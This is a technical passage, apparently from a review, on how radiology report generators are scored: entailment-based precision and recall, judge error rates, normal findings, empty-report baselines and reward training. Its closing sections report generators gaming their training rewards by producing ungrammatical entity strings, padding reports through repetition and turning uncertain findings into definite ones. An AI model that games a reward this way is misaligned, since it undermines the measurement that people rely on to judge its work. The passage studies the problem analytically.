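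Recalibration mostly fixes this. A correction fitted on half of the studies reduced Jev's average gap on the other half from 0.124 to 0.008. The correction hardly affects the ranking of sentences, so AUROC stays the same. However, it requires labelled data, and a correction learned from planted errors may not suit a real generator's errors.

A judge can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, which should make its output repeatable, but Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers on RadNLI still varied between runs.

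*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* ran several metrics five times on the same 50 report pairs. RadFact, at temperature zero and with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, gave identical scores in all five runs for 88% of the pairs. RadMatch did so for 82% of pairs at temperature zero but only 10% at its default temperature of one.

Jev never gave the same score in all five runs, because its probabilities shift slightly with each call. Even so, it ranked the reports more consistently than RadFact did, with a median rank correlation between runs of 0.99 against 0.93. This is probably because one flipped verdict in a draft of six statements changes RadFact's precision by 17 percentage points, whereas a small shift in one probability barely changes a sum of probabilities. The comparison also favours Jev somewhat, since its runs reused the same split statements while RadFact repeated its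 whole procedure.

### What an error rate of 8% does to a measured precision

Llama 3's accuracy was 92.0%, so 8% of its judgments were wrong. These errors lower the measured precision when the model rejects an entailed statement and raise it when the model accepts one that is not entailed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let the sensitivity be the share of entailed statements that the judge accepts, and the specificity the share of other statements that it rejects. Then, on average,

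measured precision = sensitivity × true precision + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true precision)

Here "true precision" is the figure that a faultless judge would produce from the same statements and the same reference report.

Assume first that the judge errs equally often in both directions, so that sensitivity and specificity are both 92%.

| True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92.0% |
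| 90% | 83.6% |
| 70% | 66.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 24.8% |

The errors pull every score towards 50%. A perfect generator would appear to get 8% of its statements wrong. MAIRA-2's measured precision of 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR would be only slightly below the true figure of 53.5%. Differences between generators shrink by 16%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.4.

The assumption of equal error rates may well be wrong, and a single accuracy figure can't be used to check it. If we assume only that 8% of all verdicts on MAIRA-2's statements are wrong, the true precision could be anywhere from 44.9%, if every error is a wrongful acceptance, to 60.9%, if every error is a wrongful rejection. The published 95% interval for the score, 51.8% to 54.2%, is far narrower because it reflects only which reports happened to be in the test set.

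RadFact needs six or seven verdicts for an average report. If each has an 8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about four in ten reports contain at least one wrong verdict. This error rate is tolerable in an average over thousands of reports, but not when someone uses the score to decide whether one particular draft is safe.

A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true precision:

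true precision = (measured precision + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a sample of statements that people have labelled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a measured score of 30%, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled cases.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is small. With both rates at 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one point in the measured precision becomes an error of five points in the corrected precision. Researchers can reuse the same labelled sample for another generator only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. That is doubtful if one generator copies the phrasing of the reference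 reports and the other paraphrases. A judge that often fails to recognise paraphrases would reject more of the second generator's correct statements, and the correction would not remove the resulting difference in precision.

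## How the judgements become precision and recall

RadFact turns the judge's verdicts into scores by counting them. It calculates one share for each direction of the check, and researchers often combine the two into a third figure, F1:

logical precision = generated statements that the reference report entails / all generated statements

logical recall = reference statements that the generated report entails / all reference statements

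F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

False findings lower precision and omissions lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does. A draft with one safe statement might have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is 18%.

### A worked pair

Suppose each report splits into four statements. The last column gives the correct outcome when a judge checks the statement against all of the other report.

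| Report | Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Left effusion | Entailed |
| Generated | No pneumothorax | Entailed |
| Generated | Right lower lobe opacity | Not addressed |
| Generated | Heart enlarged | Contradicted |
| Reference | Moderate left effusion, slightly larger | Not addressed (size and growth missing) |
| Reference | Heart size normal | Contradicted |
| Reference | No pneumothorax | Entailed |
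| Reference | Left basal atelectasis | Not addressed |

The reference entails two of the four generated statements, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. The draft entails one of the four reference statements, so recall is 1/4, or 25%. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75, which is 0.33.

The effusion counts towards precision but not towards recall. The reference's detailed statement entails the draft's vaguer one, but "left effusion" does not establish that the effusion is moderate or has grown. RadFact gives no partial credit, so the draft loses as much recall as if it had not mentioned the effusion.

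RadFact's F1 is slightly unusual because its precision and recall can have different numerators. In information retrieval, both normally use the number of relevant documents found. In RadFact, each direction has its own list of statements and its own verdicts, so the numerators can differ even when the two reports agree completely. If the reference contains "bilateral effusions" and the generated report lists the left and right effusions separately, two generated statements count as supported but only one reference statement does, giving numerators of two for precision and one for recall.

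In this pair, the added opacity lowers only precision, and the omitted atelectasis lowers only recall. The heart size error lowers both, because the draft asserts something the reference rules out and fails to convey what the reference says. Correcting "heart enlarged" to "heart size normal" would raise F1 from 0.33 to 0.60, whereas deleting the opacity would raise it only to 0.36.

Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting separately as well as F1. *RadMatch*, for example, compares ten models using its own scores rather than RadFact's. One model, RGRG, writes a sentence for each region of the chest. On MIMIC-CXR, it had the fourth-highest recall but also the third-most unsupported claims, a pattern that a single combined score would hide.

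### An earlier and more lenient score

The score that Miura and colleagues built from their inference model, called fact_ENTNLI, counts entities (body parts and observations) instead of statements. For each entity, the method takes the sentence that contains it and finds the most similar sentence in the other report. The entity earns credit in either of two cases:

- The other report contains the same entity, and the similar sentence does not contradict the entity's sentence.
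- The similar sentence entails the entity's sentence, whether or not the reports share the entity.

The second case allows for synonyms, such as "cardiomegaly" in one report and "enlarged heart" in the other. Precision is the share of generated entities that receive credit, recall is the share of reference entities that do, and fact_ENTNLI is their harmonic mean.

If we take one entity from each statement in the worked pair, the generated entities are effusion, pneumothorax, opacity and heart. Assuming the inference model makes no mistakes, the first two earn credit. Opacity does not, because the reference neither contains the word nor entails the statement. Heart does not either, because the generated and reference sentences about it contradict each other. Precision is 2/4, the same as before.

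Recall rises from 1/4 to 2/4. Both reports contain "effusion", and "left effusion" does not contradict "moderate left effusion, slightly larger", so the reference entity counts as recalled despite the missing details. F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

This leniency seems fair when a draft finds the effusion but omits its size, but the same rule also gives credit when a draft invents details. If the draft reported a "large left effusion" and the reference only a "left effusion", the word "effusion" would still earn credit, because the reference does not rule out a large one. A draft that names the wrong side can also earn credit, because Miura and colleagues' training rules label left and right effusions as neutral. RadFact would reject both errors.

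Miura and colleagues added the inference step to tighten fact_ENT, a simpler and even more lenient score. fact_ENT gives credit for any entity that the draft shares with the reference, so a generator trained to maximise shared entities could gain by naming too many diseases. In the R2Gen example, the only shared entities were "pleural" and "effusion", which gave the draft a fact_ENT score of 33.3 out of 100. The draft's sentence about a growing left effusion contradicts the reference sentence "There is no left pleural effusion", so fact_ENTNLI withdraws the credit for those two words in the draft.

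### Adding up discrepancies

A score can also be a total instead of a share. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* uses the three probabilities that Jev returns for each statement (supported, contradicted and not addressed) and adds up the ones that indicate a discrepancy:

discrepancy count = sum over generated statements of [p(contradicted) + p(not addressed)] + sum over reference statements of p(not addressed)

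Lower is better. The second sum leaves out contradictions because the first has already included them, so each disagreement counts once.

Suppose Jev gives every answer in the worked pair a probability of 0 or 1. On the generated side, the opacity and the enlarged heart each add 1. On the reference side, the atelectasis adds 1, and the normal heart adds nothing because it is a contradiction. The total is then 3, and only the effusion remains.

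Whether the effusion adds to the total depends on how the definition of support treats a missing size. Jev's definition requires the severity to be compatible, not identical. Taken literally, it lets "left effusion" support "moderate left effusion, slightly larger", and the total stays at 3. Under strict entailment, the draft would count as not addressing the size or the growth, and the total would be 4, a third higher.

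The count treats the heart differently from F1. Correcting the statement about the heart lowers the total by one, and so does deleting the statement about the opacity. Deleting the false statement about the heart leaves the total unchanged, because an omission counted on the reference side replaces the contradiction counted on the generated side. The count is closer than F1 to how a radiologist would edit the draft, since the heart needs only one correction.

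The total is not a count of errors, although it looks like one. The study sorted the 100 RadEvalX pairs into ten groups by their scores from the seven-question version of Jev. The highest group had an average score of 8.53, but radiologists had counted an average of only 5.30 errors in it. The total can also include fractions of errors. If Jev gives a generated statement a 60% chance of being supported, that statement adds 0.4 to the total whether it is right or wrong.

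### Shares and counts reward different drafts

Two drafts can have the same number of errors but very different precision. If one draft has four statements, another has twelve, and each includes two false findings, precision is 50% for the first and 83% for the second, but the false findings add 2 to the discrepancy count of each. Precision is more useful for judging how far to trust a typical statement, while the count is more useful to someone who has to correct the draft, because each false finding needs a correction however much correct text surrounds it.

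A count has its own weakness, which is that longer reports offer more opportunities for error. A generator tested on intensive-care patients, with several tubes and several abnormalities each, will collect more discrepancies than an equally good one tested on healthy people. Dividing by the total number of statements in both reports reduces this effect. The normalised count for the worked pair is 3/8 or 4/8. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* also calculates precision and recall by averaging the probabilities of support, so the same verdicts can yield either kind of score. (The choice affects how well the scores agree with radiologists' error counts.)

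Bannur and colleagues evaluated MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR with both RadFact and CheXprompt, which has GPT-4 compare the two reports and count the errors. CheXprompt found an average of 2.29 errors per draft, 2.21 of them clinically significant, and only 4.8% of drafts had no errors. The share of drafts without errors bears most directly on whether a doctor could sign a draft unread, and it can't be calculated from average precision. An average precision of 50% could mean that half the statements in every draft are wrong, or that half the drafts are entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

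### Averages over many reports, and reports with no statements

There are two ways to average over the thousands of reports in a test set. Suppose a generator writes two statements about one patient, both entailed, and ten about another, four of them entailed. The average of the two precisions, 100% and 40%, is 70%. Pooling all the statements gives 6 out of 12, or 50%.

Averaging over reports gives every patient equal weight, whereas pooling statements across reports gives more weight to patients with long reports, who are often sicker. Both methods are reasonable, but a paper should state which it used. Only a pooled precision of 50% strictly means that half of the generated statements are entailed.

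F1 is even more sensitive to the order of the steps. Suppose one draft has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the average F1 is 0.33. But averaging precision and recall first gives 60% for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.60, well above the score of either draft.

Precision is undefined for a report with no statements, since the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This can happen even when the generator has written something, because RadFact's splitting rules remove technical remarks and interpretation. A draft that contained only "low lung volumes" and "appearances suggest pneumonia" would have no statements left.

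*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* sets the precision of an empty report to zero. Leaving such reports out of the average would let a generator raise its precision by writing nothing about difficult images. If nine drafts each have a precision of 60% and a tenth is empty, the average is 54% with the zero and 60% without the empty draft. F1 raises the same problem because it is undefined when precision and recall are both zero, and the study sets it to zero as well.

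An error count can make an empty draft look good. In the worked pair, an empty draft would score 4, one for each reference statement it failed to address. The actual draft also scores 4 if the missing size counts as unsupported, even though it found the effusion. The reference reports in IU-Xray contain an average of only 0.65 significant findings each, according to *RadMatch*. A generator that wrote nothing would therefore make about 0.65 significant errors per report, which looks low even though its recall is zero.

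### Published scores

The table shows RadFact scores, in per cent, for three generations of Microsoft's chest X-ray model. Bannur and colleagues published the scores for MAIRA-1 and MAIRA-2. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for MAIRA-X, which Microsoft developed with the Mayo Clinic.

| Generator | Test reports | Logical precision | Logical recall |
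|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-1 (2023) | MIMIC-CXR | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| MAIRA-2 (2024) | MIMIC-CXR | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| MAIRA-2 (2024) | PadChest | 57.3 | 49.2 |
| MAIRA-2 (2024) | IU-Xray | 71.4 | 67.6 |
| MAIRA-X (2025) | MIMIC-CXR | 61.0 | 55.1 |

From MAIRA-1 to MAIRA-2, precision rose by nearly five points but recall rose by only one, and the 95% intervals for recall overlap. MAIRA-2 made fewer unsupported statements without clearly covering more of the reference report. MAIRA-X scored higher on both measures. Its developers trained it on 3.1 million Mayo Clinic studies, then for one more pass on the MIMIC-CXR training reports before this test.

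Sharma and colleagues list slightly different scores for MAIRA-2, 52.5% and 48.6%. Their other scores for MAIRA-2 match those of an earlier variant that Bannur and colleagues used in some experiments, which probably explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with MAIRA-X.

MAIRA-2 scored 18.5 points higher in precision on IU-Xray than on MIMIC-CXR, although its training data included MIMIC-CXR and not IU-Xray. Bannur and colleagues suggest that IU-Xray may be easier, which seems likely because most of its reports are normal. The gap is more than twice the difference between MAIRA-2 and MAIRA-X, so comparing generators tested on different collections makes little sense.

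Changing the software can also change the scores. Microsoft's test examples for checking a new judge do not cover the splitting step, so two laboratories could both pass the test and still get different scores for the same drafts.

### What a precision of 52.9% means

MAIRA-2's precision of 52.9% means that the judge found support in the reference report for about 53% of the generated statements. Some of the other 47% contradict the reference, but others describe things the radiologist did not mention or add a detail to a finding that both reports contain. The judge will also have wrongly rejected some, so not all of the 47% can be counted as hallucinations.

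The thoracic radiologist's review of twenty MAIRA-2 drafts suggests how large the difference can be. The drafts came from GR-Bench, a private set of US reports, and the radiologist accepted 123 of their 135 sentences (91%) unchanged. On the whole GR-Bench test set, MAIRA-2's logical precision was 74.1%, so the reference reports did not entail about 26% of its statements, while the radiologist wanted to change only 9% of the sentences reviewed. The size of the gap is uncertain because one radiologist reviewed only twenty drafts, and it may be different for MIMIC-CXR.

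The radiologists who reviewed MAIRA-X accepted 97.4% of its sentences unchanged, compared with 97.8% for the original reports. This review used Mayo Clinic images, so the figure is not directly comparable with the precision of 61.0% on MIMIC-CXR. The clinical scores were high when Sharma and colleagues scored the drafts against the radiologists' edited versions, as expected, since an edited draft keeps most of the original sentences. But the result shows how much a score depends on whether the reference began as the draft or as a separate report.

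In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), board-certified radiologists marked a hallucination in 69 of 360 ratings (19.2%) of MAIRA-2's reports on emergency department X-rays. This is a share of report ratings, not of statements, so it neither confirms nor refutes the RadFact score. A report with one invented finding counts fully towards the 19.2%, even if its other nine findings are correct.

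Precision is also a poor guide to hallucination in the narrow sense, such as a comparison with an image the model never received. Bannur and colleagues tested this with an earlier variant of MAIRA-2 on 2,181 MIMIC-CXR studies with a prior examination. They measured how often each version's reports mentioned a comparison with a prior examination.

| Version | Logical precision | Reports that mention a comparison |
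|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | 52.6% | 85.6% |
| Trained and tested without the earlier study or the comparison section | 50.6% | 75.8% |
| Trained with both, tested without them | 45.5% | 38.6% |

The second version never received an earlier image or report, yet three-quarters of its reports mentioned a comparison, and its precision was only two points below that of the full model. About 92% of the reference reports also mention a comparison, so a guess such as "unchanged" will often match. Precision alone would favour the second version over the third, even though the second invents more comparisons. The third version wrote about half as many baseless comparisons, but its precision was five points lower than the second's, probably because it had learned to rely on inputs it no longer received.

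### Boxes on the image

RadFact also has scores for reports that mark where each finding lies. For each entailed statement, RadFact compares the statement's boxes with the boxes of the sentences the judge cited as evidence. The statement's boxes pass if at least 50% of their pixels fall inside the combined evidence boxes. For example, if the evidence for "bilateral pleural effusions" is one sentence about the left side and one about the right, RadFact combines the boxes from both.

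The test depends on direction, just as entailment does. Suppose the reference box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the generated box measures 40 by 40. If the generated box lies entirely inside the reference box, it passes in the precision direction. In the recall direction, the reference box fails because the generated box covers only 1,600 of its 10,000 pixels, or 16%. Like "left effusion" in the worked pair, the small box is correct but incomplete.

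Two pairs of scores use this test, and they differ in the denominator:

grounding precision = generated statements with boxes that pass both checks / generated statements with boxes that pass the entailment check

spatial precision = generated statements with boxes that pass both checks / all generated statements with boxes

Suppose a draft has ten statements with boxes. The reference entails six of them, and four of those six have boxes in the right place. Grounding precision is 4/6, or 67%, and spatial precision is 4/10, or 40%. Grounding precision leaves out boxes drawn around invented findings because its denominator includes only entailed statements, so Microsoft added the spatial scores. Grounding recall and spatial recall apply the same formulas to the reference statements.

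An experiment by Bannur and colleagues shows how grounding precision can mislead. They trained a version of the model only on reports with boxes, without the much larger set of ordinary reports. Its logical precision on GR-Bench fell from 73.5% to 68.9%, but its grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. A smaller share of its statements were correct, but the correct ones had better boxes.

The full model's scores on the two collections with boxes are as follows, in per cent. PadChest-GR is a subset of PadChest to which annotators added boxes.

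| Score | GR-Bench precision | GR-Bench recall | PadChest-GR precision | PadChest-GR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical, all statements | 74.1 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
| Grounding | 68.8 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Spatial | 33.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 23.8 |
| Spatial divided by grounding | 49 | 38 | 46 | 31 |

Bannur and colleagues did not publish the last row, but it follows from the definitions. Spatial precision and grounding precision have the same numerator, so dividing the first by the second gives, among generated statements with boxes, the share that the reference entails. This is exact for pooled statements and approximate for averages over reports. On GR-Bench, the reference entailed about 49% of generated statements with boxes, compared with 74% of all generated statements. The drafts entailed only about 38% of reference statements with boxes, compared with 73% of all reference statements.

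Annotators draw boxes only around abnormalities that have a definite location, not for statements such as "no pneumothorax" or "lungs are clear". MAIRA-2 therefore did much worse on abnormalities with a definite location than its overall scores suggest, because the many normal and negative statements raised its average.

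## Normal findings, silence and uninformative reports

Normal and negative statements can make up most of a report. They accounted for six of the seven statements in the short example that GPT-4 split for RadFact. A generator can often get these statements right without using the image, because most patients do not have most diseases. Radiologists also differ in how many of these statements they include. A score that counts every statement equally therefore depends partly on how many normal findings each report lists.

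### When the reference does not mention a finding

A radiologist who sees intact ribs can write "no rib fracture" or not mention the ribs. If the reference report doesn't mention them, RadFact counts "no rib fracture" in the generated report as not entailed, so this true and harmless remark lowers precision as much as an invented lung mass would.

RadMatch treats a finding that the reference doesn't mention as absent. A draft statement with no counterpart in the reference is an error only if it asserts an abnormality, so the invented mass counts as an error but "no rib fracture" does not. RadMatch also doesn't penalize a draft for omitting routine normal statements, but it does penalize omitting negatives that matter. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), RadMatch counts a critical error when the draft leaves out "no pulmonary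 embolism", because the draft hasn't answered the doctor's question.

The argument for RadMatch's rule rests on how radiologists write. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive language—image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, note that reports name abnormalities that are present but often omit absent ones, because the list would be too long. The usual exceptions are suspected abnormalities that prompted the examination. If a report does not mention the ribs, the radiologist probably saw no fracture. Strict entailment also penalises differences in house style. A generator trained on long reports would lose precision at a hospital where radiologists write short ones, even if it read the images equally well.

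RadFact's rule needs fewer assumptions. A radiologist might not mention a finding because it is absent, because it seemed unimportant, or because they missed it, and strict entailment does not require the judge to guess which, or to sort statements into normal and abnormal. The rule also penalises long lists of normal remarks, which a doctor has to read through. Under RadMatch's rule, a generator can list any number of diseases as absent without penalty, as long as the reference mentions none of them.

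When the reference does not address a draft statement, the two rules differ only if the statement reports a normal finding. Both count an unmentioned abnormality against the draft, even if the draft is right and the radiologist overlooked it. RadMatch's rule seems better for measuring invented findings, because a statement such as "no rib fracture" is rarely an invention when the reference omits it.

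### How normal statements dilute a serious error

Suppose the reference report states only four normal findings: no effusion, no pneumothorax, normal heart size and normal mediastinum. The patient also has intact ribs, a normal spine and no free air below the diaphragm, but the radiologist did not mention these. The table compares three possible drafts.

| Draft | RadFact precision | Precision on abnormal statements only | Unsupported abnormalities |
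|---|---|---|---|
| An invented lung mass | 0/1 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% | 1 |
| The four normal statements and the invented mass | 4/5 = 80% | 0/1 = 0% | 1 |
| The four normal statements and true negatives on ribs, spine and free air | 4/7 = 57% | undefined | 0 |

The draft with the invented mass has higher precision than the draft in which everything is true. F1 does not correct this, because both drafts have 100% recall. F1 is 0.89 for the draft with the mass and 0.73 for the one without it.

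If a generated report contains one hallucinated mass and four normal statements that match the reference report, its precision is 80%. With nineteen matching normal statements, precision would be 95%, but a doctor might still send the patient for a CT scan or a biopsy because of the mass.

### Scoring abnormal findings only

Wald and colleagues adapted RadFact to chest CT and calculated it in two ways. RadFact-CT (+/-) uses all statements, while RadFact-CT (+) leaves out those that describe normal anatomy or the absence of an abnormality. In both versions, GPT-4o judges entailment, and the score is the F1 of logical precision and logical recall.

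They tested nine image encoders, which turn a scan into numerical features. They attached the same small language model to each encoder and trained it to write findings sections for CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans with reports. COLIPRI is their own family of encoders. The last column gives agreement on 18 abnormalities, as labelled by RadBERT, a classifier for CT reports. All scores are F1, in per cent.

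| Encoder | RadFact-CT (+/-) | RadFact-CT (+) | RadBERT, averaged over abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 68.7 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Merlin | 68.2 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| CT-FM | 67.4 | 11.5 | 20.3 |
| COLIPRI-CM | 67.0 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| COLIPRI-CRM | 66.9 | 22.4 | 44.9 |

On all statements (+/-), the nine encoders scored within 2.4 points of each other, and CT-CLIP came first. On positive findings alone, COLIPRI-CM scored nearly twice as high as CT-CLIP (95% intervals 21.7 to 24.0 and 11.4 to 14.2). The COLIPRI encoders were also well ahead on RadBERT, which does not use entailment. Wald and colleagues conclude that the many normal statements dominate the (+/-) score and can mask a low sensitivity to disease. Even COLIPRI-CM had a logical precision of only 26.9% and a recall of 19.7% on positive findings, so a reader who saw only the (+/-) score would overestimate the accuracy of all nine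 encoders' reports as well as choose the wrong encoder.

The positive-only score gives no credit for "no pulmonary embolism", however important that answer is. A draft that wrongly denies a nodule loses the same recall as one that does not mention nodules, although the false reassurance may be more dangerous. If the patient is healthy and the draft correctly reports nothing abnormal, neither precision nor recall is defined, so the generator gets no credit for recognising a normal scan.

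It also requires a person or model to decide which statements are positive. Wald and colleagues used a language model to make a similar selection when preparing reports for training. All 50 of the extracted positive findings they checked appeared in the original reports. But in one sample report the model left out "Heart size increased" and degenerative changes in the bones, which may or may not count as disease, and it missed calcification in the wall of the aorta altogether. A score based on such a selection would exclude the omitted findings from both precision and recall. Publishing both scores is better than choosing one.

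### A report written without seeing the image

Normal findings can also be used to test whether a generator is useful at all. *RadMatch* compares 23 generators with a single normal report used for every patient. For chest X-rays, this report is the most common normal findings section in the training data, copied word for word. It contains no information about the individual patient, but a radiologist could use it as a starting point.

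The table gives RadMatch's average number of significant errors per report, which excludes errors on routine findings. The first three collections contain chest X-rays and the others CT scans. A model counts as beating the template only if the difference is statistically significant.

| Test reports | Empty report | Normal template | Best model | Models that beat the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
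| MIMIC-CXR | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| IU-Xray | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus | 3.16 | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |
| CT-RATE (chest) | 2.09 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdomen) | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
| AMOS-MM (abdomen and pelvis) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |

CheXagent-2, the best model on MIMIC-CXR, beat the template by missing or contradicting fewer significant reference findings, 1.45 per report against the template's 2.48. This outweighed its additional unsupported claims, 0.63 per report against 0.05. MAIRA-2 also beat the template on MIMIC-CXR, with 2.28 errors per report.

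On CT, 38 of the 41 combinations of model and collection were significantly worse than the template. Some models appeared to write what is common in their training data, whatever the scan showed. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. The generator Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those whose reference described a prostate.

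RadMatch's rule for silence does not count the template's normal statements as errors when the reference report doesn't mention them, but this does not explain the template's result on CT. The empty report contains no normal statements, yet it scores almost the same as the template, and the same 38 runs also have higher average error counts than the empty report.

A stronger objection is that a missed finding and an unsupported one count equally. Seven CT runs would beat the template if an unsupported finding counted half as much as a missed one, and thirteen would if it counted a quarter as much. Someone who uses a draft as a second reading might accept such a weighting, because a radiologist can delete a false finding more easily than notice a missing one. But seven other runs missed at least as much as the template did and would lose to it at any weighting. Some unsupported findings may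 also be real ones that the radiologist left out. On AMOS-MM, 69% of the best model's unsupported claims would have to stop counting as errors before it matched the template.

The template is still useless as a detector, with zero recall of significant findings on AMOS-MM and CTRG-Chest. Yet GREEN, which asks a language model to count clinically significant errors, ranked it first on three of the four CT collections. CheXbert's labels ranked it last on both chest CT collections because they measure the detection of abnormalities. *RadMatch* does not include RadFact in this ranking, but the RadFact-CT results suggest that a score based on all statements might also rank the template highly where reference reports use similar lists of normal findings.

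### The empty report

An even simpler test is to count how often a metric rates an empty report better than a real draft. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) scored an empty report and MAIRA-2's draft for each of 150 MIMIC-CXR studies. The table gives the percentage of studies in which the empty report was rated better, with ties counting as half.

| Metric | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
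| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

A metric that rarely scores a blank page above the draft is not necessarily good. BLEU-4 almost always scores the draft higher because a blank page shares no words with the reference, but its agreement with radiologists is poor. CRIMSON, which had the highest overall agreement with radiologists' rankings in the same paper, scores the blank page higher in more than half of the studies, probably because it evaluates only abnormal findings. A blank page contains no false abnormal findings, and if the patient is healthy, it omits no real ones either.

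The table does not include RadFact. If the software sets the undefined precision of an empty report to zero, RadFact's F1 is also zero, so the empty report could tie with a draft that scored zero but could never beat any draft. An empty report can beat a draft on error counts, as the CT results show.

RadRef, the metric that Schwartz and colleagues propose, has a third rule for silence. It does not use a reference report. Instead, a vision-language model estimates from the image the probability p that each of 69 findings is present, and the draft earns points as follows, before weighting for clinical relevance and confidence:

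- p − 0.75 if it reports the finding
- 0.25 − p if it denies the finding
- 0 if it does not mention the finding

If the estimated probability of an effusion is 0.80, reporting it scores 0.05, denying it scores −0.55, and leaving it out scores 0. The scoring therefore penalizes a wrong denial but not an omission, which only misses a small gain. The positive-only version of RadFact-CT does not distinguish between the two.

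Schwartz and colleagues tested the rule's effect by measuring how often RadRef scored the radiologist's report higher than MAIRA-2's draft. The full version did so in 66.5% of studies. Without a separate category for unmentioned findings, the figure fell to 48.6%, no better than chance. But RadRef also scored 23.4% of the radiologists' reports below zero, and so below an empty report. Some of those reports may contain errors, but the rate depended heavily on which model estimated the probabilities, which suggests that many of the low scores came from poor estimates.

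### Training a generator on an entailment score

A score that can rank reports can also train a generator. Miura and colleagues used fact_ENTNLI, their score for entities in sentences that agree with the reference, as a reward in reinforcement learning. For each set of images, the generator produces one report by sampling words at random according to their probabilities and another by always choosing the most likely word. The training step then depends on the difference between their scores:

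gradient of the loss = −(score of sampled report − score of most-likely-word report) × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled report

If the sampled report scores 0.45 and the other scores 0.38, the update makes the sampled report more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.07. If the sampled report scores lower, the update makes it less likely.

In training, Miura and colleagues gave the entailment reward a weight of 0.495, BERTScore the same weight, and ordinary next-word prediction the remaining 0.01. The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR, with precision, recall and F1 measured by CheXbert on five common findings.

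| Training objective | CheXbert precision | CheXbert recall | CheXbert F1 | fact_ENTNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 24.4 |
| With BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 33.0 |
| With BERTScore and shared entities (fact_ENT) | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 34.8 |
| With BERTScore and entailment (fact_ENTNLI) | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 37.9 |

As intended, the entailment reward raised precision by 4.0 points compared with the reward for shared entities, so the generator reported fewer diseases that the reference did not support. But recall fell by 8.1 points and F1 did not change. Precision also rose and recall fell on the Indiana University reports. Most of the improvement in F1 over next-word prediction came from BERTScore, which does not test entailment.

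The radiologists' evaluation in this study provides little evidence about the entailment reward because, to save money, Miura and colleagues tested only the version of their generator trained with BERTScore. Two radiologists compared 100 pairs of reports and preferred that version in 36.5% of judgements and R2Gen in 12.0%, and found no difference in the rest.

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) replaced the entailment reward with one based on RadGraph's entities and relations. Its best generator scored 43.3 on fact_ENTNLI, compared with 37.9 for the generator that Miura and colleagues had trained on that score. Its CheXbert F1 was also higher, at 62.2. The architectures differed, but the two generators had similar scores before reinforcement learning (26.8 and 24.4 on fact_ENTNLI), so the reward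 probably accounts for much of the gap. Two radiologists also preferred the RadGraph-trained generator to the entailment-trained one on average. An entailment score is therefore not necessarily the best reward, even when the goal is a high entailment score.

Both kinds of training can remove uncertainty from reports. In one example from Miura and colleagues, the reference contains "Superimposed mild edema cannot be excluded", but the entailment-trained generator produced "There is mild pulmonary edema". fact_ENTNLI can still give credit for the word "edema". The RadGraph-trained generator of Delbrouck and colleagues recovered none of the observations that the references marked as uncertain, and it turned 30% of the uncertain words into definite findings or denials.

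### Padding and repetition

A generator can also raise its reward without describing the image better. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a generator trained only on entities produces ungrammatical strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural", because the reward does not require sentences. They therefore also trained with BERTScore and next-word prediction. With this combination, the median report was 7% shorter than the median reference, so reinforcement learning does not always produce longer reports.

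CheXalign is a 2025 method by Hein and colleagues for improving chest X-ray report generators without human feedback. According to *RadMatch*, it used GREEN to pick the better reports, and the trained generators wrote reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

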